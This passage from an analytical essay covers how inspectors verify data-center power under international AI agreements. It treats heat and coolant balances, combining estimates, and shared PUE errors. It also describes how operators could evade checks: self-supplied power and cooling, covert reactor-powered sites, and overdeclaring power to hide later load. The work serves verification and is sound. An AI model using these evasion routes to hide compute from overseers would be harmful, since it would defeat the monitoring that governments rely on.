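If the load has its own electricity supply and its own cooling, the heat check misses it entirely. Its electricity bypasses the meter and its heat bypasses the measured pipes, so the same 20 MW is missing from both sides of the balance. More accurate instruments can't help, because the residual would still be zero. The inspector has to find the equipment by counting every cooler and generator on the site or walking through the buildings.

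If the load is somewhere else, the inspector has to search for a hidden data center, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a separate problem from monitoring known ones. They conclude that nobody can rule out an actively concealed facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. With Rubin chips, such a facility would draw only about 4 to 44 MW.

Grid records might not reveal such a site either. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly. People may be a better source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists construction workers, maintenance staff and equipment suppliers among those who would know about an undeclared site and could report it.

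If an operator declares more power than it uses, the residual is negative. Coolant readings would show this directly, and a shortage of cooling equipment can reveal a large overstatement, as it did at Colossus 2. A site that declares 120 MW but draws 100 MW can later add a 20 MW load without producing a positive residual. Unmeasured heat also makes the residual negative, so the inspector should find the cause before relying on later readings. Testing for errors in both directions at the same overall false-alarm rate raises the detectable mismatch from 5.9 to 6.5 MW.

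### When does a second kind of evidence help?

If two estimates have independent errors, the inspector can average them, giving more weight to the more accurate one. The error of the result is:

combined error = 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ error₁² + 1 ÷ error₂²)

At the 100 MW site, combining a coolant estimate that has a 2 MW error with a water estimate that has a 4 MW error reduces the error to 1.8 MW. The smallest detectable load falls from 5.9 to 5.2 MW, a modest gain for a lot of extra work. Adding a cooler count to the coolant readings changes almost nothing. Combining two independent estimates helps more when their errors are similar. If both have 4 MW errors, the smallest detectable load falls from 12 MW with either one alone to 8.3 MW with both.

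The better reason to have a second estimate is to catch mistakes. Suppose a site declares 100 MW but draws 112 MW, and a wrong specific heat makes the coolant estimate 11 percent too low. The coolant estimate would then be about 100 MW, matching the declaration. The water estimate would be 112 MW, which is 12 MW above the declaration and well over the 6.6 MW excess that triggers its alarm.

An inspector who averaged the two would get 102.4 MW, and the combined alarm level is 2.9 MW above the declaration, so there would be no alarm. The inspector should compare the estimates before averaging them. (Letting either one trigger an alarm has a cost too, because it nearly doubles the false-alarm rate.)

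None of this works if the estimates share the same mistake. Suppose an inspector estimates the site's power once from its chips and once from its cooling equipment, and both methods correctly give 87 MW of IT power. The inspector then multiplies both by an assumed PUE of 1.4 and gets 122 MW twice. But the real PUE is 1.145, and the site draws the 100 MW it declared. Because the two estimates agree, the inspector could wrongly conclude that the operator is hiding 22 MW.

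The same thing happens with less extreme errors. If each IT estimate has an independent error of 5 percent and the PUE has an error of 10 percent, each facility estimate has an error of about 11 percent. Treating the two facility estimates as independent gives a combined error of 7.9 percent and a detectable load of 23 MW. The correct figures are 10.6 percent and 31 MW, because both estimates share the PUE error and averaging them does not reduce it. The inspector can avoid the problem by comparing the IT estimates with declared IT power, or by measuring the site's total heat, which does not require a PUE.

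Shared multipliers are common in published estimates. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) has nine ways to estimate a data center's power and uses the highest-ranked one for which it has data. The estimates based on racks, floor space and chips all include a PUE, so agreement among them would not be evidence that the PUE was right.

Epoch AI's estimates are not fully independent either, because it tuned its cooling model on reference data that included chip-based estimates. If its six power figures for Abilene were equally accurate, averaging them would reduce the error by a factor of 2.4 if they were independent, but by a factor of only 1.3 with an assumed correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

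Coolant and water readings can share a blind spot too, because both miss air-cooled servers whose warm air goes straight outside.
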